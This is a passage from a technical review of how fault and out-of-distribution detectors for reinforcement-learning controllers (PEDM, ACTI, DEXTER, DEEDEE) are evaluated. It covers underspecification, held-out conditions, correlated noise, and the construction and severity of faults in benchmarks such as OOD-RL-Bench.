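A detector can also lose its gain because the evidence of a fault appears in a different channel of the controller's record. The record contains the readings, the commanded actions and sometimes the actions that the machine carried out. For a stuck actuator, OOD-RL-Bench gives detectors only the commanded actions. PEDM therefore predicts what would have happened if the engine had carried out the commands, and this prediction is wrong.

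Suppose the same fault occurs on another robot, whose log records what the motors actually did. An unchanged PEDM would then predict the next state from the executed action. Because the physics has not changed, the prediction would be about right, and the fault would add no prediction error. If the log also held the commands, a two-line program that compared them with the executed actions would find the fault at the first mismatch.

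The channel that is useful for detecting delayed sensor readings can vary greatly between environments. Consecutive readings from a delayed sensor still fit together, and the main inconsistency is that the action recorded with them belongs to a later moment. When Mittag and colleagues tested this fault on LunarLander in the six-environment study, ACTI scored about 0.68, while its variant without actions scored 0.517, barely above chance. In Breakout the two scored 0.680 and 0.662. Reading the action therefore raised the score by about 0.16 in LunarLander and 0.018 in Breakout. PEDM, which also reads the action, scored 0.733 in LunarLander, the best of the fifteen detectors, and 0.540 in Breakout. Its lead over window statistics was 0.219 in LunarLander and 0.025 in Breakout.

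A likely reason is that firing an engine changes the lander's speed and tilt at once, whereas an action in Breakout moves only the paddle, a small part of the picture. In Breakout, pairing a delayed frame with the wrong action therefore creates only a small mismatch. This does not explain why the variant without actions did much better in Breakout than on the lander, so something in the sequence of Breakout frames must also reveal the delay.

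### A controller that compensates

The policy is also part of $e$. When Haider and colleagues doubled a physical quantity in a pole-balancing task, the policy still kept the pole balanced, so detectors of rare states had almost nothing to find. A less capable policy might have let the cart wander into rare states.

In the Gaussian example, suppose A now measures how rare each state is and B measures how badly a model predicts the next one. With a clumsy policy, a weak engine throws the craft off course and A's faulty mean is 2. A better policy fires the engine for longer and keeps the craft near its usual path, which lowers A's faulty mean to 0.5 and its AUROC to 0.638. The engine still delivers less thrust at each firing than B's model predicts, so suppose B's faulty mean stays at 1.6 and its AUROC at 0.871. A's AUROC was 0.050 higher than B's and is now 0.233 lower, although the simulator,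 the fault and both detectors are unchanged.

When a controller compensates for a fault, a detector of rare states can do better than one based on prediction error. For example, small, frequent corrections might keep every prediction error below the model's ordinary noise while the craft gradually settles into an unusual posture. A controller can also make a fault worse by overcorrecting, which helps the detector of rare states.

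The six-environment results provide little evidence on any of this, because a policy can compensate for a fault only while it is running. Three of the four faults were edited into finished recordings, so the policy never reacted to them. Only the stuck actuator acted during the run. On Acrobot, window statistics trail PEDM by 0.206 on average across the four faults. For the stuck actuator to account for that whole deficit, they would have to trail by about 0.82 on that fault, but two detectors that both do at least as well as chance can differ by at most 0.5. Compensation could therefore explain at most about 0.125 of the 0.206, and the rest must come from the edited recordings.

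### A threshold that no longer fits

AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so a detector can keep its entire AUROC gain in a new environment and still become useless as an alarm. On the craft with the rough motor, for example, false alarms rose from 5% to 26%. A shift in the other direction is harder to notice. If both of A's means fell by 1, false alarms at the old threshold would drop to 0.4% of clean steps, which looks like an improvement, but the detector would catch 26% of faulty steps instead of 64%.

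Detection delay is especially sensitive to the threshold. In the reference environment, with scores independent from step to step, detector A catches 64% of faulty steps when its threshold is the 95th percentile of clean scores, and the first alarm comes on average less than one step after the onset. To reduce false alarms, a designer might raise the threshold to 3.72, which only one clean score in 10,000 exceeds. The same detector, with the same AUROC of 0.921, then catches about 4% of faulty steps, and the first alarm comes on average about 22 steps after the onset.

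PEDM's published delays differ by much more than that. Its mean delay was 271.9 steps in OOD-RL-Bench, where the maximum was 334, and 12.5 steps (95% interval 11.0 to 14.6) in the six-environment study. The later study set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores instead of the maximum. The faults also changed, from nine on LunarLander in OOD-RL-Bench to four across six environments in the later study. Because of these differences, the two figures don't show a twentyfold improvement in the detector.

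The published figures partly separate the possible causes. The four later faults are all among the nine in OOD-RL-Bench, where PEDM's shortest average delay on any single fault was 115.0 steps, so dropping the other five could not have brought the average below 115. LunarLander carries one sixth of the weight in the later average of 12.5 steps, so PEDM's delay there was at most 6 × 12.5, or 75 steps. The delay fell considerably even on the same simulator with a subset of the same faults, so easier environments cannot explain the whole improvement. New policies and different fault strengths may have helped, but the threshold is the most likely main cause. Mittag and colleagues blame the maximum rule for the slow alarms in OOD-RL-Bench, where PEDM took 297.3 steps to raise an alarm on the fault that multiplies every change of state, despite an AUROC of 0.927.

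The ranking by detection delay also reversed. Window statistics were much faster than PEDM in OOD-RL-Bench, with a delay of 49.2 steps, but slower than PEDM in the six-environment study, with a delay of 38.9 steps.

PEDM's delay of 12.5 steps looks less impressive given its false alarms. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, it raised an alarm on 4.9% of clean steps. Random alarms at that rate would give an average delay of about 19 steps. Real false alarms tend to come in clusters, which makes the wait for one longer, and CUSUM had a delay of 182.5 steps with nearly the same false alarm rate. PEDM's short delay therefore does reflect some detection, but determining how much requires comparing it with the delay on clean rollouts at the same threshold.

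### Underspecification

Gains may also change because the procedure used to train the system's learned parts can be underspecified (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). This means that it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Testing on such data doesn't distinguish these models, so an arbitrary choice such as the random seed determines which one the researcher gets. The models may behave very differently under other conditions.

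One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of infection $D$. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. For example, $\beta=0.5$ per day with $D=5$ days and $\beta=0.4$ per day with $D=10$ days both give growth of 0.3 per day and fit the first weeks equally well. But by the standard formula, infections peak at 23% of the population in the first case and 40% in the second. More data from the first weeks would do little to distinguish the two.

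D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Some other changes had a much smaller effect, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for changes in brightness and 0.2 for a set of objects photographed in unusual settings. They found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on the ordinary test and its accuracy on the corrupted images, so the ordinary test could not be used to pick the most robust copy.

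They also trained ten copies of a system that diagnoses eye disease from photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera not used in training. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera's test set was small, with 287 images compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the variation was still larger in a statistical test that accounted for the difference in size ($p=0.007$).

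This problem differs from a mismatch between training and use. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if mismatch were the only problem, identically trained models should all fail in the same way.

Their experiments concern predictors, not anomaly detectors, but the argument applies quite directly to a detector like PEDM. PEDM's networks learn only from clean transitions, and a fault can produce transitions unlike any of those. Two sets of networks with the same error on clean transitions may therefore extrapolate differently and give a fault different scores. Likewise, two policies with equal rewards in clean flight may handle a jammed engine quite differently.

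Later work has found that the effect persists. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognizer six times with different seeds. On held-out recordings of the kind used for training, the six versions' word error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they spread over 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest. Enlarging one of the test sets from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings shrank the uncertainty about each version's gap in error rate between accent groups ninefold, but the spread between versions hardly changed, from 1.273 to 1.219. Extra rollouts of a single policy likewise make its measurement more precise without reducing the variation between training runs.

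When Ginjala and colleagues more than doubled their training data and used more varied recordings, the random seed affected most of their fairness measures less, but it still had some effect. They could not separate the effect of quantity from that of variety. More data alone seems unlikely to solve the problem, because the spread across seeds had grown when they went from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech.

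Two studies suggest that which detector performs best depends on the classifier it monitors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests each of 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers and finds that the interaction between classifier and detector accounts for a major part of the variation in AUROC. Even the most consistent detector had an average rank of only 5.15 out of 21. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a benchmark of the same size, in which all 56 classifiers share one architecture but differ in how they were trained. No detector was best for every training recipe. Changing the recipe is a bigger change than changing the seed, so this is evidence of dependence on the trained model more than of underspecification in the strict sense. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*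 (2025) uses simulation to show that, once variance between seeds is included, a larger observed difference is needed to support a claim that one medical-imaging model beats another.

For controllers, the best available evidence is the spread across the ten policies that Mittag and colleagues trained in each environment with the same recipe. On HalfCheetah, a detector that scores the rarity of each state-action combination had a mean AUROC of 0.877, with an interval from 0.798 to 0.938. PEDM's interval was 0.965 to 0.972. The interval widths imply a standard deviation between policies of roughly 0.11 for the first detector and 0.006 for PEDM. If only one policy had been tested, PEDM's mean lead of 0.092 could easily have come out near zero or twice as large. They kept all ten policies regardless of performance, so some of the spread may come from policies that run badly, which an ordinary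 test of reward would have caught.

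## Choosing what to hold out

A detector's results under one set of conditions are a poor guide to its results under another. To support a broader claim, a researcher has to test on held-out conditions, meaning ones that played no part in the detector's development. A fault that is absent from the training data still does not count as held out if it influenced the designer's choices about the detector.

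### Four ways a test condition can leak in

A test condition can influence a detector at four points:

- fitting, which sets the parameters that the program learns, such as the weights of PEDM's networks
- threshold setting, which determines when the alarm sounds
- design, which covers whatever a person decides, such as the length of a window
- selection, which determines which of several finished detectors a paper recommends

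A jammed engine is held out from any one of these only if nobody used jammed-engine rollouts, or results from them, at that point.

Fitting a detector and setting its threshold only on clean rollouts keeps faults out of both steps. In their six-environment study, Mittag and colleagues also used separate seeds for each purpose. For every policy, they collected 30 clean rollouts for fitting, 20 for estimating the usual score at each timestep, 20 for setting the threshold and 20 for testing. Most of the remaining risk is that faults influence how the detector is designed and selected.

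Selection alone can produce an apparent gain. Suppose 15 detectors are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent standard error of 0.01. The highest-scoring detector will on average score 0.017 above its true value. Detectors that share rollouts also share some of their errors, which reduces the bias, but only fresh conditions remove it. Mittag and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their three main comparisons before they saw any results. However, they then recommended ACTI-Forward, a control version that drops one of ACTI's two models, partly because it raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner. The recommendation is sensible, but ACTI-Forward now needs to be tested on new faults because the existing ones helped select it.

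### A fault that is new only to the model

ACTI averages its score over the last $L$ steps. Mittag and colleagues fixed $L=20$ in advance and later measured the effect of other values. For faults of middle severity, AUROC was 0.929 without averaging and 0.969 with $L=20$. Suppose a designer instead tried several values and kept the one that worked best on a jammed engine. The models would still learn from clean rollouts alone, so no learned parameter would be fitted to the fault. But the designer would have tuned $L$ to it, and as much as 0.040 of the reported AUROC could come from that choice.

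A long average may not help with other faults. All four faults in that comparison lasted until the end of the rollout, which favors long averages. Averaging 20 independent scores divides their standard deviation by √20, so a lasting fault that raises every score by one standard deviation puts the average 4.5 of its own standard deviations above normal. A glitch that raises the score by four standard deviations for three steps puts the average only 2.7 above normal. A test with only lasting faults would not reveal this weakness.

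In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several leading image detectors on different sets of outlier images and tested them on the same benchmark. The false-positive rate at 95% recall varied enough with the tuning set to change the detectors' ranking.

A simple remedy is to tune the detector on one kind of outlier and test it on another. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) used one dataset of normal images, a second of outliers for tuning and a third of different outliers for testing. They tested each method on 308 such combinations and found that the usual two-dataset test gave optimistic results. On realistic, high-dimensional images, accuracy approached chance.

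A researcher could do the same with clean rollouts, practice faults and test faults, but the two sets of faults must differ in substance. OOD-RL-Bench includes one fault that multiplies every change of state by a constant and another that gradually increases the same multiplier. Tuning a detector on the first and testing it on the second would hold out very little. Mittag and colleagues warn that later detectors could overfit to their public faults, and they recommend withholding whole families of faults.

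### What each kind of hold-out tests

Researchers can withhold many things besides faults, and each supports a different claim.

| Withheld | Example for the lander | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | New initial pushes | The result holds for other flights with the same policy and faults |
| Severities | A fault strength between two that the designer tried | The result holds for other strengths of a known fault |
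| Controllers | A separately trained policy | The method suits other policies for the same task |
| Fault types | A delayed sensor, after development on jammed engines | The detector finds faults its designer did not plan for |
| Tasks | Landing on a different pad | The detector does not mistake an unfamiliar job for a fault |
| Environments | Acrobot | The method suits other dynamics and sensors |
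| Physical robot | A real craft | The simulation was close enough to real sensors, wear and disturbances |

When a test holds out controllers, tasks, environments or the physical robot, the claim it supports also depends on whether the researcher refits the detector on new clean data. A good result after refitting supports the claim that the method works in the new setting. Without refitting, it supports the much stronger claim that the existing fitted detector works there.

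The number of withheld items also limits the claim. Suppose a researcher withholds four fault types and a detector finds them all. Even if those four were a random sample of the faults that the craft will meet, a detector that finds only 47% of such faults would still find all four about one time in twenty, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. ACTI's interval of 0.953 to 0.963 reflects variation between policies on a fixed set of faults, so it does not describe how the detector would do on a fifth fault.

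### Noise that is correlated over time

A researcher can choose a held-out fault at random from a list or because it violates an assumption that existing detectors share. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier benchmarks mostly added fresh random noise at every step or made a constant change such as higher gravity. A smudge on a camera lens instead pushes many successive readings in the same direction. Nasvytis and colleagues argued that detectors based on one-step prediction would miss such patterns, since the effect on any single step may be slight.

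They generated the noise with an autoregressive process, in which each value depends on earlier ones. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be a fresh random shock at step $t$ and let $\phi$ set the strength of the dependence. The three kinds of noise are

$$Y_t=\varepsilon_t,\qquad Y_t=\phi Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad Y_t=\phi Y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t.$$

With $\phi=0.9$, the same six shocks give these series:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
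|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated (the shocks) | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| 1-step correlation | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 2-step correlation | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.20 | −0.58 | 1.18 | −0.82 |

The second series drifts slowly instead of jumping around zero. The third interleaves two such series, one on the odd steps and one on the even steps, so neighboring values are unrelated.

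Correlation also makes the noise larger. Its variance settles at $1/(1-\phi^2)$ times that of the shocks, or 5.3 times for $\phi=0.9$, so a detector could succeed just by responding to the increase. Nasvytis and colleagues report that they changed only the correlation and kept the magnitude constant. Keeping the variance constant requires smaller shocks.

In their simplest scenario, nothing moves and each reading is only noise. A model trained on uncorrelated noise learns that the current reading doesn't help predict the next, so it always makes the same spread of guesses. Its error depends only on the next reading, whose distribution stays the same when the noise becomes correlated. The expected AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, however strong the correlation.

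The argument is weaker when the state changes over time, because the current reading then helps to predict the next. A model that treats a noisy reading as the true state makes an error of about $Y_{t+1}-Y_t$, where $Y_t$ is the noise at time $t$. This error has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\rho$ is the correlation between consecutive noise values. Noise with 1-step correlation has $\rho=\phi$, which changes the error variance, while noise with 2-step correlation has $\rho=0$, the same as independent noise. A one-step predictor should therefore miss the 2-step noise but might detect the 1-step noise.

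### DEXTER and its results

DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues proposed, computes hundreds of statistics, including autocorrelations, from the last ten readings of each state variable. It passes them to an isolation forest, a set of random trees that repeatedly split the data. The trees isolate an unusual window of readings after few splits, which gives it a high anomaly score. DEXTER uses one forest per state variable and averages their scores.

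Nasvytis and colleagues tested it on the cart and pole, on Acrobot and on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that reaches for a target. They added noise to the readings in all three. On the cart and pole and on Reacher, they also ran a version that disturbs the state itself before each transition, which alters the dynamics. They used three strengths of noise, which lowered the policy's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%, and trained a policy under uncorrelated noise at each strength. The noise became correlated at a random point in each test rollout.

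The baselines were PEDM and two statistical changepoint detectors, which look for shifts in a stream of data. The table gives AUROC for 1-step and then 2-step correlation. Where there are three strengths, this report averages the scores over them. The table also includes DEEDEE, the later detector from Aljaafari and colleagues, where they tested it.

| Scenario | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
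| Noise alone, nothing moves | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.89 / 0.83 | not tested |
| Readings, cart and pole | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.87 |
| Readings, Acrobot | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.90 / 0.86 | not tested |
| Readings, Reacher | 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.84 / 0.78 |
| State, cart and pole | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.78 |
| State, Reacher | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.78 / 0.77 |

PEDM performed at chance when nothing moved, as expected from the argument. The better changepoint detector scored 0.79 and 0.77 there, though both were near chance on Reacher. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 individual tests. PEDM clearly succeeded only on noisy readings from Reacher with 1-step correlation, and that success disappeared with 2-step correlation.

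That success is hard to interpret because Nasvytis and colleagues report whichever is larger, AUROC or 1 − AUROC. A reported 0.84 could be a raw 0.16, with *lower* scores after the change. The variance formula above would predict lower scores, since positive correlation makes the errors smaller. However, when Nasvytis and colleagues gave PEDM a CUSUM alarm that responds only to rising scores, it detected the change in about 18 to 21 steps on these tests. PEDM's errors therefore probably rose, for reasons the formula doesn't account for. The reporting rule also keeps every figure at or above 0.5, so a useless detector will average slightly better than chance.

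Score drift could also have inflated the results, because Nasvytis and colleagues compared steps before and after the change without clean twins. If the change is equally likely at any step and the researcher pools the rollouts, a detector that outputs only the step number has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. DEXTER scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on all ten minor faults that Nasvytis and colleagues borrowed from Haider and colleagues, which is suspiciously uniform for such different and mostly tiny changes. However, drift probably doesn't explain the main result. DEXTER did well in the scenario where nothing moves, which has no early or late phase of a task. Mittag and colleagues' version of DEXTER also passed their null test for drift.

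DEXTER's advantage was specific to this kind of fault. On the severe faults from Haider and colleagues' cart-and-pole tests, PEDM averaged 0.96 and DEXTER 0.62. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using the two together.

### What later studies add

DEEDEE uses only two statistics per window, the mean and a similarity measure, and averaged 0.855 on noisy readings, against DEXTER's 0.806 on the same scenarios. Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 of these tests, but their table shows PEDM ahead in one, 0.87 to 0.82. Their count of seven wins over DEXTER includes a tie.

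Neither of DEEDEE's statistics measures correlation over time, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why it works. The mean probably explains it, because averaging over a window of ten readings largely cancels uncorrelated noise but not correlated noise. With $\phi=0.9$ and the size of the noise held constant, the standard deviation of the window's mean is 2.7 times as large under 1-step correlation as under no correlation, and 2.1 times as large under 2-step correlation. A detector that looks at several readings together can therefore find correlated noise without a statistic designed for that purpose.

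The evidence that DEEDEE beats DEXTER is weaker than the evidence that PEDM fails. The baseline figures in these tests match those of Nasvytis and colleagues to two decimal places, so Aljaafari and colleagues probably reused them instead of running every detector on the same rollouts. The noise was also not new, since it had been public since 2024, and they tuned the width of the similarity measure on 100 further episodes. If their description is literally correct, every episode switches to correlated noise partway through, including the 45 used for training, so the fault was not held out even from fitting.

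In the six-environment study, DEXTER averaged 0.905 (interval 0.900 to 0.910) and PEDM averaged 0.917 (0.914 to 0.921). The four faults behind these averages were independent noise in the readings, readings that drop to zero, an abrupt shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. None was time-correlated noise of constant size, so the averages don't necessarily contradict the 2024 result. Mittag and colleagues also wrote their own implementation of DEXTER, so a difference in its performance could come from the code.

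Nearly all of PEDM's lead in that study comes from Acrobot, where it scored 0.904 and DEXTER scored 0.832. Without Acrobot, the two averages are equal to three decimal places. In the 2024 tests on the same environment, DEXTER averaged 0.88 and PEDM 0.53. The policies and protocols differed, but the difference in the kind of fault is the most obvious reason for such a large reversal. The new figures count against any claim that DEXTER is the better detector in general. Refuting the narrower claim would require evidence that PEDM can detect correlated noise of constant size, preferably 2-step noise tested against clean twins.

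### Faults that no detector could find

A held-out fault may also be an unfair test. If it produces the same data as normal operation, no detector can succeed, and a low score is no evidence against any of them. For any detector, let $\delta$ be the largest possible gap between the share of faulty cases and the share of clean cases that an alarm rule can flag. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le 1-\frac{(1-\delta)^2}{2}.$$

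With $\delta=0.2$ the best possible AUROC is 0.68, and with $\delta=0$ it is 0.5. Training a detector only on clean data also requires guessing where the faults will lie. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that when normal and anomalous data may overlap, no learning method is guaranteed to approach the lowest achievable error. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that several such negative results become positive under a weaker standard of learnability, but perfect detection is still impossible in general when the two overlap.

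*Testing the Test* (2026) examines image benchmarks that treat one category as anomalous and the rest as normal. It holds out each category in turn and tests three standard detectors. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, some held-out categories had AUROCs well above 0.5, but others fell below 0.5, meaning the detectors tended to rate them as more typical than the normal images.

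Reversing the score would improve detection for those categories but worsen it for the others, and nobody knows in advance which kind of anomaly will occur. Taking the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC after each test hides this problem. A detector can instead be designed before testing to treat unusually high and unusually low scores alike. ACTI does this by measuring the absolute distance between the score and its usual value on clean data. On Breakout at middle severity, this gave 0.922, while the signed score and its reverse gave 0.491 and 0.548.

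*Testing the Test* proposes a check that needs no detector. It finds each example's $k$ nearest neighbors and computes the share that carry a different label, called "leakage". If three of a faulty example's five nearest neighbors are clean, its leakage is 0.6. Average leakage was low for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images on which detectors behaved fairly consistently, and high for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, where they did not. The evidence covers only three datasets, and low leakage does not guarantee that a detector will do well.

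With equal numbers of clean and faulty examples, complete mixing gives a leakage of about 0.5. When applying the check to a controller, the researcher should exclude neighbors from the same rollout, since adjacent steps are nearly identical and would make leakage look too low. The researcher should also exclude each faulty example's clean twin, because a slightly altered reading may be closest to its own unaltered copy.

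The examples must also contain evidence that a detector could use. Single readings with 2-step noise have the same distribution as clean ones, and so do pairs of neighboring readings when the noise is all that can be observed. Someone who checked only single readings or such pairs would wrongly conclude that the fault is undetectable, but a window of three or more readings can reveal it. Delayed readings on the lander can also seem undetectable. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.504 on them, the density detector 0.509 and DEXTER 0.508, but PEDM, which also uses the action, scored 0.733.

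A second check is to train an ordinary classifier on labeled clean and faulty windows, with the actions included, and test it on new seeds. If it succeeds, the data contain evidence of the fault, and a detector that fails has missed evidence it could have used. If it fails, the fault may be undetectable, or the classifier may be too weak or have too little training data. The classifier can't replace a detector, because it was trained on examples of the fault.

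A researcher should run both checks before scoring any detector, because dropping a fault after seeing the scores is another form of selection. Screening faults without seeing the scores can still make a benchmark easier. Mittag and colleagues chose faults and severities this way, but their rules excluded delayed readings from four of the six environments, so the main comparison did not include that fault.

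## Building shifted conditions and setting their severity

After choosing which faults to test, a researcher must decide how to produce rollouts that contain them and how strong to make each fault. Either decision can change a detector's AUROC by several tenths.

### Edited recordings and live faults

Testers can produce a faulty rollout by altering a recording of a clean one, or by applying the fault in the simulator while the policy is running, so that the policy reacts to it. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues edit recordings for the five faults that corrupt sensor readings. They apply the other four during the simulation because those affect the actuators or the dynamics.

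The distinction matters when an actuator sticks. If the lander's left engine jams on and the policy commands the main engine at step 170, the log records the command for the main engine.

| Rollout | Logged action | Motion in the recorded states |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Main engine | The descent slows |
| Clean recording with the action overwritten | Left engine | The descent slows |
| Live fault | Main engine | The craft moves sideways and tilts, and the policy reacts |

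The edited recording is inconsistent because it pairs a left-engine firing with motion that the main engine caused, and it lacks the fault's later consequences. A detector that reads only states would give it the same scores as the unedited recording, for an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On the live fault, the density detector, which reads only states, scored 0.919, the best of the eight detectors. Editing the states instead would require working out where the jammed engine pushes the craft, what the policy commands there, and where that command leads, which amounts to a live run.

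Editing a recording is an easy way to simulate a sensor fault, but it represents a fault only in the detector's copy of the readings, such as one caused by a bad link between the robot and a monitoring station. The policy still receives good data, so its performance doesn't change. Danesh and Fern instead corrupted the readings before the policy received them, and their lander's average reward fell from 213.5 to 185.8 with noisy sensors and to 124.4 with sensors shut down.

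Editing a recording can also create evidence that a real fault would not leave. When the recorded readings are delayed by $k$ steps, the log pairs an old state with the action that the policy chose for the current one. With a real delay, the policy would receive the old state and choose its action from that, so the pair would look normal. In the six-environment study, Mittag and colleagues tested edited delays on Breakout. The density detector, which uses only states, scored 0.481, and a detector of rare state-action pairs scored 0.624. Much of that difference probably comes from the mismatched pairs and might disappear with a real delay, although a delayed controller would also behave differently, which could leave other evidence.

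Live faults can be unrealistic too. Danesh and Fern simulated wind on the lander by replacing a share of its left or right commands with no action and reinforcing the opposite ones, which is closer to an actuator fault. LunarLander's own wind setting pushes the craft directly. According to the Farama Foundation, its strength follows

$$w_t=\tanh\!\big(\sin(2k(t+C))+\sin(\pi k(t+C))\big),$$

with $k=0.01$ and a random offset $C$, and the user sets the maximum force. The two waves have periods of about 314 and 200 steps, so the wind changes slowly. Depending on $C$, the craft may meet a strong gust as soon as the wind starts or almost none for dozens of steps. Two rollouts with the same setting can therefore contain faults of very different strength.

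### The nine faults in OOD-RL-Bench

Each fault in the benchmark has a severity $q$ between 0 and 1. Three of them change the dynamics in the same basic way. Let $\bar s_{t+1}$ be the state that the normal simulator would produce next. The fault multiplies the change of state by a factor $c_t$ and writes the result back into the simulator before the policy acts again:

$$s_{t+1}=s_t+c_t\,(\bar s_{t+1}-s_t).$$

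From the onset $t_0$, the factor is

$$c_t=\begin{cases}1+1.5q & \text{for dynamics scaling}\\[2pt] 1+1.5q\,\min\!\big(1,\tfrac{t-t_0}{200}\big) & \text{for gradual drift}\\[2pt] 1+1.5q \text{ if } a_t=a^*,\ \text{otherwise } 1 & \text{for action-conditioned dynamics,}\end{cases}$$

where $a_t$ is the policy's command and $a^*$ is one chosen action, the main engine in the lander's case. Observation delay replaces each reading with an older state and leaves the logged actions alone:

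$$o_t=s_{t-k},\qquad k=\lceil 10q\rceil .$$

At $q=0.8$, dynamics scaling immediately multiplies every change by 2.2, while gradual drift reaches a factor of only 1.06 after ten steps and 1.6 after a hundred. With observation delay at the same severity, the observed state is from eight steps earlier.

The table lists, for each of the nine faults, the highest AUROC that any of the eight detectors achieved against clean twins at the same timesteps.

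| Fault | What it does | Method | Best AUROC | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds independent noise to every reading | Edited | 0.999 | Window statistics |
| Correlation break | Shuffles some readings across time | Edited | 0.999 | Window statistics |
| Feature dropout | Sets each reading to zero with probability $0.8q$ | Edited | 0.998 | Window statistics |
| Regime switch | Shifts all readings and increases their spread | Edited | 0.997 | Density |
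| Dynamics scaling | Exaggerates every change of state | Live | 0.927 | PEDM |
| Stuck actuator | Repeats a held action with probability $q$ | Live | 0.919 | Density |
| Gradual drift | Slowly builds up to dynamics scaling | Live | 0.869 | PEDM |
| Observation delay | Reports old states | Edited | 0.697 | PEDM |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Exaggerates changes only while the main engine fires | Live | 0.636 | PEDM |

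Four of the five edited faults leave little room for detectors to improve. Noise makes the readings jump at every step, and dropout produces exact zeros that clean readings seldom contain. Delay is much harder to detect because every reading is a real state from a normal flight. The action-conditioned fault is absent whenever the main engine is off.

A user who does not know which fault will occur cannot choose the best detector for it. Choosing the best detector for each of the nine faults gives an average score of 0.893, while using PEDM for all nine gives 0.874.

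Mittag and colleagues intend dynamics scaling to imitate a change in mass, friction or motor strength, and they describe their live faults as proxies. The imitation is crude because a craft under this fault at $q=0.8$ moves 2.2 times its velocity multiplied by the time in one timestep, whereas a heavier craft still moves exactly that product. Comparing the position and velocity readings would therefore reveal the fault but not a real change of mass. The score of 0.927 may be higher than a detector would achieve on real changes of this kind.

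### Severity sweeps

A severity sweep runs the same fault at several strengths and scores the same detector on each. OOD-RL-Bench includes one for PEDM under dynamics scaling, with 20 rollouts per severity:

| Severity $q$ | Factor $1+1.5q$ | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 0.564 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 0.397 |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 0.287 |
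| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 0.170 |

The AUROC of 0.927 in the table of nine faults matches the value at severity 0.8. At severity 0.1, the same fault would have been the hardest of the nine to detect, with an AUROC below the 0.636 for action-conditioned dynamics. A ranking of faults by difficulty therefore depends on the severity chosen for each, and severity 0.5 of one fault has no particular relation to severity 0.5 of another.

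The choice of severity also affects the comparison between detectors. In the six-environment study, ACTI, the detector the study proposes, scored 0.923 at the weakest of five strengths, and PEDM scored 0.827. The gap was only about 0.01 to 0.02 at the upper strengths and averaged 0.041 over all five. A researcher who saw these results before choosing a strength could accurately report a gain of either 0.10 or 0.01, and one who was proposing the detector would have an obvious reason to report the larger gain.

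Chance adds to the problem, as it does when a researcher picks the best of several detectors. More rollouts would reduce the error due to chance, but not the bias from picking a shift strength at which the proposed detector really is better.

A researcher can avoid both problems by setting severities without looking at detector scores. Danesh and Fern set theirs using pilot tests of the policy, and corrupted at most 20% of the sensor readings so that the craft would not fail immediately. Haider and colleagues concentrated on minor and severe changes, and left open how strong a change between the two must be before a detector should raise an alarm.

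The faults Danesh and Fern used still differed in severity after their pilot tests. On LunarLander, the four sensor faults cut the average reward from 213.5 to about 147, and the four changes of dynamics cut it to about 104. The range chosen for a fault can also include the normal value. Danesh and Fern list 9 to 10 as the range for the lander's altered gravity, which includes the 9.8 they give as normal. Some rollouts in that set may therefore contain almost no fault, and no detector could do well on them.

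### Qualifying faults without detector scores

For the six-environment study, Mittag and colleagues designed a more systematic procedure and applied it to each of the 54 pairs of environment and fault before they scored any detector.

1. Run a pilot policy from twenty starting seeds at each of a series of severities.
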